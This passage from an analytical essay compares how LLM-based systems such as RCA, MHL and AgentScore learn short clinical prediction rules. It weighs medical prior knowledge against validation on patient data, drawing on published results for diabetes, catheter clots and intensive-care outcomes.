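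Three rules are too few to establish the explanation, and RCA does not run on GPT-5. However, it does run on GPT-4.1, which made 52 errors on the CRT test patients when unaided, and its scores imply that 51 of them were false positives. A batch of 25 such errors would usually contain at most one ill patient, fewer than the three in the worked example. If the batch contained no ill patients, none of the 544 "no disease" rules could be wrong about any patient in it. The mix of errors should change in later passes as the rules improve.

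### Combinations missing from the summary

The statistical summary covers all the training patients, so it could in principle correct mistaken impressions from a small batch. But it describes each variable separately, so it doesn't show how often two findings occur together.

Suppose that 20% of patients with heart disease have a blood pressure above 160 and 30% have diabetes. The share with both could be anything from 0% to 20%. If the figures for patients without heart disease are 10% and 20%, the share with both is between 0% and 10%. The combination could be more common in either group, and a checking model given only the summary cannot determine which. The summary does show that each condition is more common among patients with heart disease. That is a good reason to doubt a rule that predicts "no heart disease" from both, but it does not prove that the rule fits the data badly.

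The summary is more informative about one-variable rules, but it can also encourage the model to write them. The difference in mean BMI between patients with and without diabetes is easy to see, but the model has to combine several percentiles to find the false alarms.

MHL has a similar limitation. It gives the model statistics on how each variable is associated with the outcome. Xu and colleagues leave out statistics on combinations because these can be unstable in small datasets or when one outcome is rare, and they expect the model to propose combinations itself while writing the rules. This choice is reasonable, since a table of combinations based on a handful of ill patients would be full of accidental patterns like the 230 above. But the model then has to find combinations largely from its medical knowledge. Xu and colleagues also point out that a variable with a weak association can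 be informative in combination with others. MHL ranks the variables by their individual statistics and puts only the highest-ranked entries in the prompt, so some such variables may never reach the model.

### Short rules and familiar associations

RCA's prompt for the reflecting model includes the instruction "Keep the rules brief" and requires each rule to be a short sentence, general enough for any patient. These requirements are sensible, but the easiest way to meet them is to leave out conditions. "If BMI is above 25, predict diabetes" is short and can be applied to any patient, whereas CURB-65 would be hard to fit into a short sentence because it has five findings, their cut-offs and a count.

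The request for brevity cannot be the whole explanation, because the same prompt also led to better rules that are short but still combine several findings. The final CRT rule base predicts CRT for a patient with a D-dimer of 2.0 or more if the patient has one other moderate risk factor. It requires two such factors if the D-dimer is from 1.0 to 1.99, and at least three if it is lower.

A model that reduces a rule to one condition will probably keep the most familiar one. Medical textbooks, health websites and news articles often link BMI with diabetes but seldom report how many people with a high BMI do not have diabetes. A model trained on such text could easily learn the association without learning how poorly BMI alone classifies patients. This is an inference about the training data, but several experiments show that models depend heavily on what they learned in training.

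*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) compares four language models' predictions on public datasets, including one on diabetes, with and without variable names and a task description. Accuracy fell substantially without this information. The drop is unsurprising because the models had no training examples to learn from, but it shows that their predictions were based largely on the meaning of the names.

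Showing a model example patients may do little to change which variables it lists as most important. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, to predict acute kidney injury in 300 hospital patients and to list the five variables that mattered most. They compared its lists with those of XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, trained on 8,000 patients. Four example patients raised Qwen's accuracy from 49% to 68%, but the overlap between the two methods' lists, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.15 to 0.20. Larger models may adapt better. Without examples, Qwen did not correctly identify any patient with kidney injury, so unaided models do not always over-predict disease.

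A language model can also give a familiar pattern more weight than the evidence about the patient. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases. The two cases in each pair differ in the findings that distinguish two similar diseases, so their correct diagnoses differ too. When GPT-5 diagnosed the original case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered case 52% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 61% of the time. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% valid, so poorly made cases are unlikely to explain most of these errors. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A model that overlooks contrary findings in a complete case could also overlook a few exceptions in a batch of 25.

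### Reliance on one prominent finding

One-variable rules would also be easier to explain if models tended to rely on a single prominent finding when they assess patients. The best recent evidence for this comes from emergency triage, where a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models rated the urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in each conversation. The first four turns contained the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. Most of the 475 conversations were computer-generated from real records, and two emergency clinicians wrote the other 50.

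The ratings improved little, and sometimes got worse, as the models received more of the conversation. When Srirag and colleagues removed parts of the conversation, taking out the chief complaint changed the ratings at every point, but taking out later turns, which included vital signs and medical history, hardly changed them. The models made little use of this later information in their ratings, even though Claude and GPT-5.5 could list the warning signs in it when asked.

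In another test, the models and three clinicians could wait for more information before giving a rating. The clinicians generally waited longer. Their agreement with the correct ratings was between 0.89 and 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the best model scored 0.30. When the models read a complete written record instead of a conversation, they scored 0.59 to 0.70. RCA also gives the model a complete record, so this kind of anchoring may be weaker there.

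Doctors can make similar mistakes. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) compared an older version of ChatGPT with 72 junior doctors on cases with a prominent but misleading detail. One patient with stomach cancer, for instance, had a father with a stomach ulcer. When the misleading detail came at the start, accuracy dropped from 58% to 25% for ChatGPT and from 54% to 39% for the doctors.

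However, models do not always depend on one finding. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave five small models different subsets of the findings in each case and measured how strongly the models preferred each diagnosis. Single findings accounted for only 18% of the effects they measured, and combinations of two or three accounted for the rest. Medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects and judged 111 medically valid and 11 invalid. In one invalid effect, "no recent travel" counted in favour of an asthma attack. Some single findings did have a large influence. One model changed its diagnosis of a patient with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, when Liao and colleagues removed the family history of the disease from the case.

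These models were choosing between diagnoses, which is different from writing a rule. A model may consider several findings when assessing a patient and still write a rule that omits most of them. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested this more directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty sets of labelled points, each with only two variables, and asked it to classify new points and state the rule it had used. In 14 of the 20 tasks, the stated rule did not match the pattern in the data. In four of those 14, the model's predictions were still largely right.

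Garnelo and Czarnecki tested how the number of variables affects a model's predictions by rewriting datasets with different numbers of columns, mixing the original variables at random. The model's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while that of eight standard statistical methods stayed level or improved. With about 16 columns or more, the model usually did no better than always guessing the most common answer. But when one column contained the answer, the model could find and copy it from among as many as 60 columns. If a model can read one column reliably but has trouble combining many, the rules it can most easily get from the data are those with one or two variables.

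The CRT records have 17 variables and the heart disease records have 19, so this difficulty could well affect RCA. The comparison is not exact, because the mixed columns had no medical meaning, so the model could not use prior knowledge about them, and it had to answer in one attempt without running code. A model that can run code could count the patients with and without the disease who meet each condition, but RCA's reflecting and checking models have to judge those numbers from a batch of errors and a summary.

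## The view that medical knowledge should decide

A batch of errors and a statistical summary contain little evidence about any single rule. Medical knowledge rests on much more evidence, from far more patients, and one view is that nobody should use a rule unless it agrees with that knowledge. RCA and MHL both try to apply this view, in quite different ways.

### The case for prior knowledge

Healthcare datasets are often small. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024) cite rare diseases and patients who drop out before follow-up as reasons. They argue that with so few patients, a predictive model may need a lot of prior knowledge to be reliable.

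In a small dataset, a risk factor such as an earlier clot can look protective by chance, and nobody could discover the mistake from that dataset alone. Evidence from other patients, such as the pooled trials that Saber and colleagues analysed, can correct it.

Prior knowledge does not have to be exactly right to be useful. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the condition for a simple case, in which the outcome is a number and the variables are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations. Before looking at the data, someone states the effect they expect a variable to have. The statement is wrong by δ, and the person treats it as uncertain by a standard deviation of τ. Combining the stated effect with data from n patients gives a smaller average squared error than using the data alone if

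n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

where σ² is the variation in the outcome that the variables do not explain. Take σ² = 1 and τ = 0.1, and suppose that the true effect is 0.3. Someone who states 0.4 is wrong by 0.1, which makes the left side negative, so the statement helps however many patients there are. Someone who states 0.5 is wrong by 0.2 and helps up to 50 patients. Someone who gets the direction wrong and states −0.3 is wrong by 0.6, and does harm from the third patient onwards. Rough knowledge of the size is therefore enough in a small dataset, provided that the direction is right. The limits would probably be higher for a yes-or-no diagnosis, which carries less information per patient.

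Knauer and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write decision trees from the variable names and the outcome to predict, without any patient data. They limited the trees to two questions per prediction, so each prediction rested on one or two variables. On average over 15 small datasets, the models' trees scored 0.15 to 0.22 lower than trees fitted to the data on an F1-score averaged over the classes. They scored higher on four of the 15, including the two private medical datasets, which concerned recovery from a knee ligament injury and from other musculoskeletal trauma. On the knee injuries, GPT-4o's tree scored 0.66, compared with 0.49 for the fitted tree.

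A score of 0.49 is about what guessing would achieve, so the trees based on general knowledge did better where the fitted tree had learned almost nothing from the data. On a public heart disease dataset, the fitted tree scored 0.78 and the four models' trees scored between 0.25 and 0.64. This fits the argument fairly well, but it also shows that short rules drawn from a model's general knowledge can be poor when the data could have produced good ones.

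The view also applies to rules that score well. The reversed CRT rule, which treats an earlier clot as a reason to predict no clot, could be right for 82% of the patients it covers, but no clinician could defend it. Doctors need a medical reason for a rule so they can judge when to set it aside. Surgery raises D-dimer, as clots do, so a doctor who knows why D-dimer is in a rule can discount a high value after an operation. If a rule's only support is its score, the doctor has no way to make that correction.

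Large studies support some markers that doctors use but cannot fully explain, so this argument should not require a rule to have a known mechanism. "No clinician could defend it" should mean that the rule has neither a plausible explanation nor good evidence from other patients.

### The instructions in RCA's prompts

RCA is meant to enforce medical soundness through instructions to the model that writes the rules and the model that checks them. Shao and colleagues use nearly the same instructions for all three diseases, changing little except the examples.

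| | Prompt for writing rules | Prompt for checking rules |
|---|---|---|
| Medical support | Medical knowledge must support every rule | Delete rules that are inconsistent with medical knowledge |
| Examples to avoid | One rule about named variables | The same rule, and one about outliers |
| Outliers | Identify them from the summary, do not use their relationship with the disease, and predict for these patients from other variables | Delete rules that use outliers as predictors, and explain in the rules how to identify outliers |
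| Generality | Rules must suit any patient | Delete rules that are too specific to certain patients |
| Form | Brief, with nothing in the output except rules | A list of short sentences |

Nearly all the disease-specific medical content in these two prompts is in the examples of rules to avoid. These examples include no list of risk factors, no normal ranges and no guideline. Shao and colleagues put some of this information in their prediction prompts. The prompt for CRT includes worked examples in which chemotherapy raises the risk of thrombosis 6.5-fold and a D-dimer below 0.5 mg/l is normal. The prompt for diabetes states that a two-hour glucose of 200 mg/dl or more is diagnostic and that 140 to 199 indicates prediabetes. The models that write and check the rules do not receive this information, although a diagnostic cut-off for glucose would be an obvious starting point for a diabetes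 rule.

The checking model also has no record of why a rule was written, because the rule-writing model may output only rules. It has to supply a medical reason of its own, and it could easily find one for a bad rule or miss the point of a good one. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues similarly prompt for round, clinically meaningful cut-offs in AgentScore, then have a model, in the role of a clinical expert, judge whether each proposed rule is plausible.

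### When brevity and generality conflict with medical knowledge

Medical knowledge is often conditional. A cut-off may be right for one age group or type of cancer and wrong for another, and a short sentence meant to suit any patient has little room for such conditions.

In the chemotherapy scenario described earlier, for example, RCA moves the D-dimer cut-off from the standard 0.50 mg/l to 1.12 mg/l, despite the instruction to respect medical knowledge. The new cut-off may well suit cancer patients better, but it comes from the statistical summary, not from medicine.

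Shao and colleagues regard this as a strength. They blame DeepSeek-R1's false alarm about a patient with a D-dimer of 0.84 on its reliance on general knowledge instead of the dataset. A D-dimer of 0.84 is above the standard cut-off, but DeepSeek-R1 seems to have applied that cut-off to a group of patients for whom it was too low.

This is a real difficulty for the view that medical knowledge should decide, but I don't think it refutes the view. It is also medical knowledge that D-dimer tends to be higher in people with cancer. The model used the general fact without the qualification, as a very short rule would.

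### MHL's table of medical knowledge

MHL asks for the medical knowledge before anyone writes a rule. Xu and colleagues give a language model a description of the task and the names of the variables, without any patient data, and ask it to fill in a table with one row per variable. Each row contains:

- the expected relationship with the outcome, such as "strong positive" or "mixed";
- a clinical rationale, which has to be specific enough to justify a rule;
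- a suggested cut-off, or an explanation of why there is no clear one;
- the model's confidence, which can be high, medium or low.

A separate program calculates statistics for each variable from the training data. MHL keeps the table of statistics separate from the knowledge table until a model receives both and drafts the first version of the prediction program. No formula weighs one table against the other, so the model has to resolve any disagreement between them. If the statistics showed fewer clots among patients with an earlier clot and the knowledge table predicted more, the conflict would at least be visible in the tables, whereas in RCA it would occur inside the model.

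The program can take one of two forms. It can be a series of if-then branches, or it can be a score:

s(x) = w₁ψ₁(x) + w₂ψ₂(x) + … + wₙψₙ(x)

Each ψ is 1 if patient x meets a condition and 0 otherwise, and each w is the number of points for that condition. The program predicts disease if the total reaches a cut-off. CURB-65 is one such score. Every branch in the code must have a comment that gives its medical rationale or "design intent". The second option is a loophole, because "reduces false positives" is a design intent but gives no medical reason.

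### How MHL revises the program

MHL runs each version on the training patients and lists those that the version misclassifies. It also lists the patients whom the previous version classified correctly but the new one misclassifies. RCA has no equivalent of this second list. The model receives a sample of both lists, the counts of false positives and false negatives, and all earlier versions with the reasons for each change. The prompt instructs the model to first fix the errors that its latest change introduced, and to make only small changes, such as adjusting one or two cut-offs or weights, or adding or removing at most two rules.

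MHL keeps every version that runs, even if it is no better than the last. It then chooses the final version on the validation data, using a ranked list of measures. If accuracy is first on the list and F1 is second, MHL uses F1 only to choose between versions with exactly the same accuracy.

The revision prompt does not include the knowledge table. Xu and colleagues reason that the table's content survives in the first program and the recorded history. Some of it surely does, but each round of changes responds to prediction errors on patient data, so a cut-off that began as a medical value can shift slightly each round while the comment beside it stays the same. Although MHL starts from medical knowledge, performance on patient data therefore determines its final program.

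The automatic checks cannot catch such drift because they cover things like the answer's format, the Python syntax and whether the code loads. Xu and colleagues state that these checks do not exhaustively verify that the medical rationale is correct. They expect errors on the training patients to expose implausible rules. This works for many bad rules but not for the reversed CRT rule, which is usually right.

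### What the knowledge table adds

Xu and colleagues tested the small-dataset argument by running MHL with both tables, with either one alone, and with neither. One dataset was a sample from UK Biobank, a large British health study, in which the task was to predict depression from substances in the blood. The other was CCID, a private critical-care database. According to Xu and colleagues, the language models had not trained on either dataset. The figures below are accuracies, averaged over three runs, on balanced test sets of 1,000 patients, where guessing gives 50%. The last column is the best result from the ten other methods they tried, such as logistic regression and XGBoost.

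| Dataset | Training patients | Neither table | Knowledge only | Statistics only | Both | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 10 | 50.3% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| UK Biobank | 100 | 51.1% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 54.8% | 57.7% |
| UK Biobank | 1,000 | 53.1% | 51.5% | 57.3% | 58.3% | 63.4% |
| UK Biobank | 3,000 | 52.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 68.8% |
| CCID | 10 | 57.0% | 58.3% | 57.1% | 64.1% | 58.2% |
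| CCID | 100 | 66.7% | 61.8% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| CCID | 1,000 | 55.8% | 59.4% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 76.9% |
| CCID | 3,000 | 55.4% | 62.9% | 71.2% | 70.5% | 75.8% |

The results on CCID largely fit the argument. Adding medical knowledge to the statistics raises accuracy by 7 percentage points with 10 training patients and by 3.5 points with 100, and makes almost no difference with 1,000 or more. MHL also beats all ten other methods with 10 patients, but is behind the best of them with 100.

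On UK Biobank, adding the knowledge table to the statistics makes no consistent difference. This may be because doctors know a lot about what endangers patients in intensive care but rather little about which blood metabolites are associated with depression, so there is less prior knowledge to add. But with only three runs, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues mostly emphasise F1, which makes MHL look better. They describe MHL as the best of the working methods on UK Biobank when trained on 10, 50 or 100 patients, but its F1 was between 0.587 and 0.623 at every training size. Predicting disease for everyone in a balanced test set gives a higher F1, 0.667.

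Predictions based on medical knowledge without statistics tend to flag too many people. With the knowledge table alone, sensitivity was higher than specificity in all eight settings. On CCID with 10 training patients, sensitivity was 0.91 and specificity was 0.26. This makes sense, because a list of risk factors gives many reasons to suspect disease but doesn't show how much suspicion is enough to flag someone.

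MHL also performed well when one class was rare in the training data. With 3,000 CCID patients, of whom only one in 51 had the outcome, its sensitivity was 0.61 and its specificity 0.81, while several other methods predicted "no" for nearly everyone. This difference is hard to attribute to medical knowledge, because Xu and colleagues did not make the routine adjustment for imbalance in the other methods, whereas MHL's revision prompt explicitly forbids programs that give almost everyone the same answer.

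In a third test, on sepsis in the public intensive-care database MIMIC, MHL adapted a finished program to a changed set of variables using only 40 new patients. Its F1 was 0.685, compared with 0.665 for a program written from scratch on the same 40 patients. Both programs were about 59% accurate, while the six other methods that adapted an earlier model reached 63% to 66%. MHL's advantage here is mainly that a doctor can read what changed in the code.

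### Knowledge from the same kind of model

The main objection to both systems is that the same language model supplies the medical knowledge and writes the rules. If the model is wrong about a variable, the error can enter the table, the rule and the check.

Zou and Liu provide the best evidence for this. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to state the expected effect of each variable in several datasets, and compared the answers with effects estimated from the full data. The errors were almost the same every time, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated answers and the two companies' models, and 0.92 to 0.99 when the question was reworded. Averaging 20 answers from Flash-Lite was no more accurate than using one. In RCA, the same model writes and checks the rules under different prompts, so its check is unlikely to be an independent opinion. But judging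 a finished rule is a different task from estimating an effect, and the errors may overlap less.

Much of the shared error arose because the models gave the effect of each variable on its own, when the question was about its effect with the other variables held constant. MHL's table requires this second kind of effect. People with a high BMI often have high blood glucose too, so a score that gives full points for each counts part of the same risk twice.

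Zou and Liu also found that the models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Ranges that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. The confidence column in MHL's table probably deserves little weight for the same reason.

The directions of the stated effects were better than their sizes, but not always good. On six outside datasets, Flash-Lite's directions agreed with the data for 50% to 88% of the variables. Across 18 outside problems with 20 training cases each, most of them not medical and some artificial, its stated effects clearly improved predictions on six and clearly worsened them on four. On a breast cancer dataset, with 20 training patients, Claude's stated effects reduced log-loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.279 to 0.247, while Flash-Lite's increased it by 16%. A stronger model may therefore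 be a considerably better source of medical knowledge.

The usual reply to the objection is that anyone can inspect a stated direction and rationale. If the table contains "earlier CRT: strong positive" and the program subtracts points for an earlier CRT, a reader can see the contradiction without any patient data. A simple script could also search for such contradictions. This reply works well for MHL but is weak for RCA, which keeps no reasons for its rules. Inspection still requires someone who knows the right answer.

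Even an accurate table would not expose every unsound rule. A correct entry for BMI and diabetes would list a positive direction, a sensible rationale and perhaps a cut-off of 25 or 30, all of which appear to support the rule "if BMI is above 25, predict diabetes". That rule is unsound because BMI does not separate people with diabetes from people without it well enough, and the table has no column for how well a variable does this. The direction entry is enough to catch the CRT and heart disease rules, which point the wrong way.

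Both weaknesses could be remedied by filling in the table from published studies and guidelines instead of a model's memory. The entry for an earlier clot could give the published odds ratio, its confidence interval and the kind of patients it came from. The entry for BMI could include the sensitivity and false positive rate at each cut-off. This would take more work than prompting a model, and for many variables the studies will not exist.

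## The view that performance on patient data should decide

Another view is that a rule should be kept or dropped based on how well it performs on patients whose data were not used to make it. On this view, using only one variable or lacking an explanation does not count against a rule. Patient data can show how often the BMI rule is wrong, even when medical knowledge makes it look reasonable.

The case for this view is strong because medical reasons are easy to find. A doctor could explain why thin cancer patients might get more clots (their cancer may be more advanced), but could also explain why heavy ones might (excess fat promotes inflammation). Counting the clots in each group shows which group gets more, at least for patients like those. The same standard applies whether a language model, a textbook or a professor of medicine proposed the rule. The BMI rule would fail this standard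 without any medical argument, because it was less accurate than always predicting "no diabetes".

### One-variable rules that predict well

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) is the best-known evidence that short rules can work. Holte's program, 1R, builds one rule for each variable. The rule groups the training examples by the variable's value, or by range of values if the variable is a number, and predicts the most common outcome in each group. 1R then keeps the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Holte compared 1R with C4, which builds decision trees that can use any number of variables. He trained both programs on two-thirds of each of 16 public datasets and tested them on the rest.

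On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. About half of that gap came from two datasets, on chess endgames and soybean diseases, and on the other 14 the average gap was 3.1 points. Five of the datasets concern human patients and have two possible outcomes:

| Dataset | Always the most common answer | 1R (one variable) | C4 (decision tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54% | 73% | 74% |
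| Breast cancer recurrence | 70% | 69% | 72% |
| Survival with hepatitis | 79% | 76% | 81% |
| Hypothyroidism | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Sick-euthyroid syndrome (abnormal thyroid tests during another illness) | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The length of a rule does not show how well it predicts. For heart disease, a one-variable rule did practically as well as a decision tree, but for breast cancer and hepatitis, one-variable rules did slightly worse than giving every patient the same answer.

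The thyroid results are less impressive than they look. In the hypothyroidism data, 1R made about three times as many errors as C4, misclassifying about 2.8% of patients compared with about 0.9%. Holte's rules can also split a variable into several ranges with different predictions, so they are more flexible than "if BMI is above 25, predict diabetes".

One variable predicts the diagnosis fairly well in the thyroid data, as expected. Doctors diagnose thyroid disease largely from hormone levels in the blood, and the datasets include those levels.

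### Tests that define a disease

For some diseases, a rule with one variable is close to being the definition. The American Diabetes Association (2026), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, accepts any of four results as evidence of diabetes:

- HbA1c of 6.5% or more (HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, and reflects blood glucose over the past two to three months);
- a glucose of 126 mg/dl or more after at least eight hours without food;
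- a glucose of 200 mg/dl or more two hours after a drink containing 75 g of glucose;
- a glucose of 200 mg/dl or more at any time, in someone with classic symptoms such as thirst and frequent urination, or with a hyperglycaemic crisis (a dangerous state caused by very high blood sugar).

The last result is enough without a repeat. For the others, a doctor needs two abnormal results unless the patient's blood sugar is unmistakably high. The two can come from different tests, even on the same blood sample, or from the same test on two occasions. If two different tests disagree, the doctor repeats the one that was above its cut-off.

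These rules are sound because diabetes is a disease of high blood sugar, which the tests measure and BMI does not. Repeating the test protects people near a cut-off, whose results may be above it one week and below it the next.

Even these rules have exceptions. Pregnancy, recent blood loss and sickle cell disease affect red blood cells and can make HbA1c misleading, so doctors then have to rely on glucose. A language model that wrote "if HbA1c is 6.5% or more, predict diabetes" would have written a good one-variable rule but left out the repeat test and these exceptions.

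### A glucose rule for the RCA data

RCA's statistical summary allows a rough comparison between RCA and a rule that uses only glucose, such as "if glucose is above 124, predict diabetes". The cut-off is the 75th percentile among patients without diabetes, so the rule is right for about three-quarters of them, or 811 out of 1,081.

Among patients with diabetes, the 25th percentile is 120.75 and the median is 142. The rule's cutoff of 124 falls between these values, so the rule finds between 50% and 75% of these patients. If patients are spread evenly between the two values, it finds about 71%.

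| | Glucose above 124 | Glucose 124 or below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 413 | 167 | 580 |
| Patients without it | 270 | 811 | 1,081 |
| Total | 683 | 978 | 1,661 |

The accuracy is (413 + 811) / 1,661, or 74%. Without the assumption of an even spread, it could be anywhere from 66% to 75%. The MCC is about 0.45, compared with at most 0.32 for the BMI rule.

Shao and colleagues report that RCA was right for 78% of 83 test patients with Qwen2.5-72B (MCC 0.54) and 75% with GPT-4.1 (MCC 0.42). Those accuracies correspond to 65 and 62 correct predictions, while an accuracy of 74% would be 61. Chance could easily account for a difference of one to four patients. GPT-4.1 also got 62 right without a rule base.

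The comparison is not exact, because the glucose figures come from the same patients whose data supplied the cut-off. This should overstate the rule's performance only slightly, since 124 was a percentile in the summary and was not found by searching for the best cut-off.

### Where the diabetes label came from

If the dataset's creators had used the same glucose result to decide who had diabetes, the rule would only repeat their decision. The eight variables and their averages match a well-known dataset that Smith, Everhart and colleagues (1988) described in *Using the ADAP Learning Algorithm to Forecast the Onset of Diabetes Mellitus*. That dataset covers 768 Pima women aged 21 or over who lived near Phoenix, Arizona, and whose community had a very high rate of type 2 diabetes.

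The label depends on a later glucose test. For each woman, Smith and colleagues chose an examination at which she did not have diabetes and recorded her glucose two hours after a glucose drink. They then recorded whether she developed diabetes within five years, which usually meant a two-hour glucose of at least 200 mg/dl. They excluded examinations less than a year before the diagnosis, because those cases might be too easy to predict.

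The glucose rule therefore predicts a later result of a test from an earlier result of the same test. This is a real prediction, but single variables rarely have this advantage. A rule for catheter clots can't have it, because there is no earlier measurement of the clot. Even with all eight variables, the program that Smith and colleagues trained on 576 of the women reached only 76% sensitivity and specificity on the other 192.

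The history of the label also changes what the rule means. A two-hour glucose of 125 is normal, and RCA's own prediction prompt puts the start of prediabetes at 140. For someone with that result, "predict diabetes" is wrong as a diagnosis, but "higher risk of diabetes within five years" would be defensible, at least for these women. The prompt's diagnostic cut-off of 200 is of little use here because women who had already reached it were not eligible, and the 95th percentile in the diabetes group is 193.

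The rule's positive predictive value is 60% in this dataset, where 35% of patients developed diabetes. If only 5% had developed it, and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be 13%.

Some of RCA's test patients may also have been in its training set. The public file that Shao and colleagues drew on has 2,768 records. Three-fifths of that is 1,661, so the summary probably describes the training part of the whole file rather than that of the 415 cases in the experiment. Since the original study had only 768 women, most of the records are probably copies. If each woman appears three or four times, roughly a fifth of the test patients would be in both sets. Copies would help a short rule less than a method that can memorise individual patients, but anyone who wants test results to decide should remove them before splitting the data.

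### How AgentScore tests a rule

AgentScore applies this view to rules from a language model. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues allow the model to propose rules of eight forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Cut-off | Blood urea nitrogen of 30 or more |
| Range | Creatinine from 1.5 to 5.0 |
| Category | Emergency or urgent admission |
| Yes-or-no fact | The patient is on a ventilator |
| Ratio or difference | Heart rate divided by mean blood pressure is at least 1.5 |
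| Count | At least two of several abnormal findings |
| "And" or "or" | Emergency-room admission, and blood urea nitrogen of 20 or more |
| Change over time, or position relative to other patients | Lung function at least 15% below the patient's best in five years |

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues estimate that a dataset with 50 variables allows about 7.6 trillion rules of these forms, which would take about 24,000 years to test at a tenth of a second each. The language model's medical knowledge narrows the search. The model receives the names of the variables, summary statistics and the scores of rules, but no patient records. It suggests one to three rules at a time, for up to 100 rounds.

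Each rule must reach an AUROC of at least 0.60 on patients set aside for validation. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC depends only on the sensitivity and the false positive rate:

AUROC = (1 + sensitivity − false positive rate) / 2

A minimum of 0.60 therefore means that the share of ill patients the rule flags must be at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of healthy patients it flags.

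AgentScore also limits overlap between rules. To compare a new rule with an old one, it counts the ill patients whom both flag and divides by the number whom at least one flags. For example, if the old rule flags 100 ill patients and the new rule flags 95 of them and no other ill patients, the overlap is 0.95. If the overlap is above 0.9, AgentScore discards the new rule unless it clearly improves on the old one. A language model then rejects any remaining rules it finds clinically implausible.

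The model next selects up to six of the remaining rules for a checklist, each worth one point. AgentScore calculates how well the checklist performs, and the model can then add or remove rules over a fixed number of steps. AgentScore keeps the version with the best validation score. It sets the high-risk threshold at the number of points that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, although users can choose another goal if missed cases are worse than false alarms.

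### What the minimum AUROC catches

The minimum AUROC is good at excluding rules that point the wrong way. The rule that predicts "no CRT" from an earlier clot is usually right because most patients don't have CRT, but its AUROC is below 0.5 in any dataset where earlier clots are more common among patients with CRT.

The same minimum also excludes some sound rules. Suppose again that 10% of patients with CRT and 5% of the others have had an earlier catheter clot. The correct rule, which predicts CRT from an earlier clot, has an AUROC of (1 + 0.10 − 0.05) / 2, or 0.525, so it fails. A finding present in fewer than 20% of ill patients cannot pass alone, even if no healthy patient has it and it could be very valuable to a doctor. The model can partly avoid this problem by joining several rare findings with "or".

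The BMI rule is borderline. Its sensitivity in the diabetes summary is at least 95%, and interpolating between the percentiles gives a false positive rate of about 77%. Its AUROC is therefore between 0.59 and 0.62, so AgentScore might well accept it. The glucose rule has an AUROC of about 0.73 and would pass easily.

Accepting the BMI condition would do less harm in AgentScore than in RCA, because a BMI above 25 would earn one point and would not predict diabetes by itself unless one point were enough for a positive prediction. It could be a reasonable checklist item, as age is in CURB-65. The checklist, more than the minimum AUROC, may therefore be AgentScore's main protection against weak one-variable rules.

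The test also needs many patients. Suppose a hospital tries it on 63 patients, six of whom have a clot, which is about the size of the CRT test set. A finding that is unrelated to clots and present in half of all patients would reach 0.60 by chance about 18% of the time. If a language model proposed 100 such findings, about 18 would pass. Such a finding would almost never pass in the hospital datasets that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues used for their main comparison, the smallest of which has 8,245 patients. Testing on patient data is therefore least reliable for small datasets, where the case for medical knowledge is strongest.

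### Results on eight hospital tasks

Six of the eight tasks use MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a hospital in Boston, and two use eICU, which covers intensive care at 208 American hospitals. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. GPT-5 proposed the rules. FasterRisk, in the table below, builds short point scores without a language model. All results are AUROCs.

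| Task | Share with the outcome | AgentScore | FasterRisk | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, atrial fibrillation | 5% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Death in hospital, heart failure | 5% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Acute kidney injury | 13% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Stay over 5 days, chronic lung disease | 42% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
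| Stay over 7 days, pneumonia | 46% | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stay over 5 days, lung cancer | 45% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Intensive care over 3 days | 25% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Need for drugs to raise blood pressure | 11% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Mean | | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On average, a checklist with at most six conditions did almost as well as logistic regression, which can give each variable its own weight. This is good evidence that short rules can be useful once someone has tested and combined them. But the comparison favors AgentScore in two ways. AgentScore could use changes over time, while methods that cannot handle such data received only the last value of each variable. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also limited FasterRisk to weights of −1, 0 and 1, although it can normally use larger ones.

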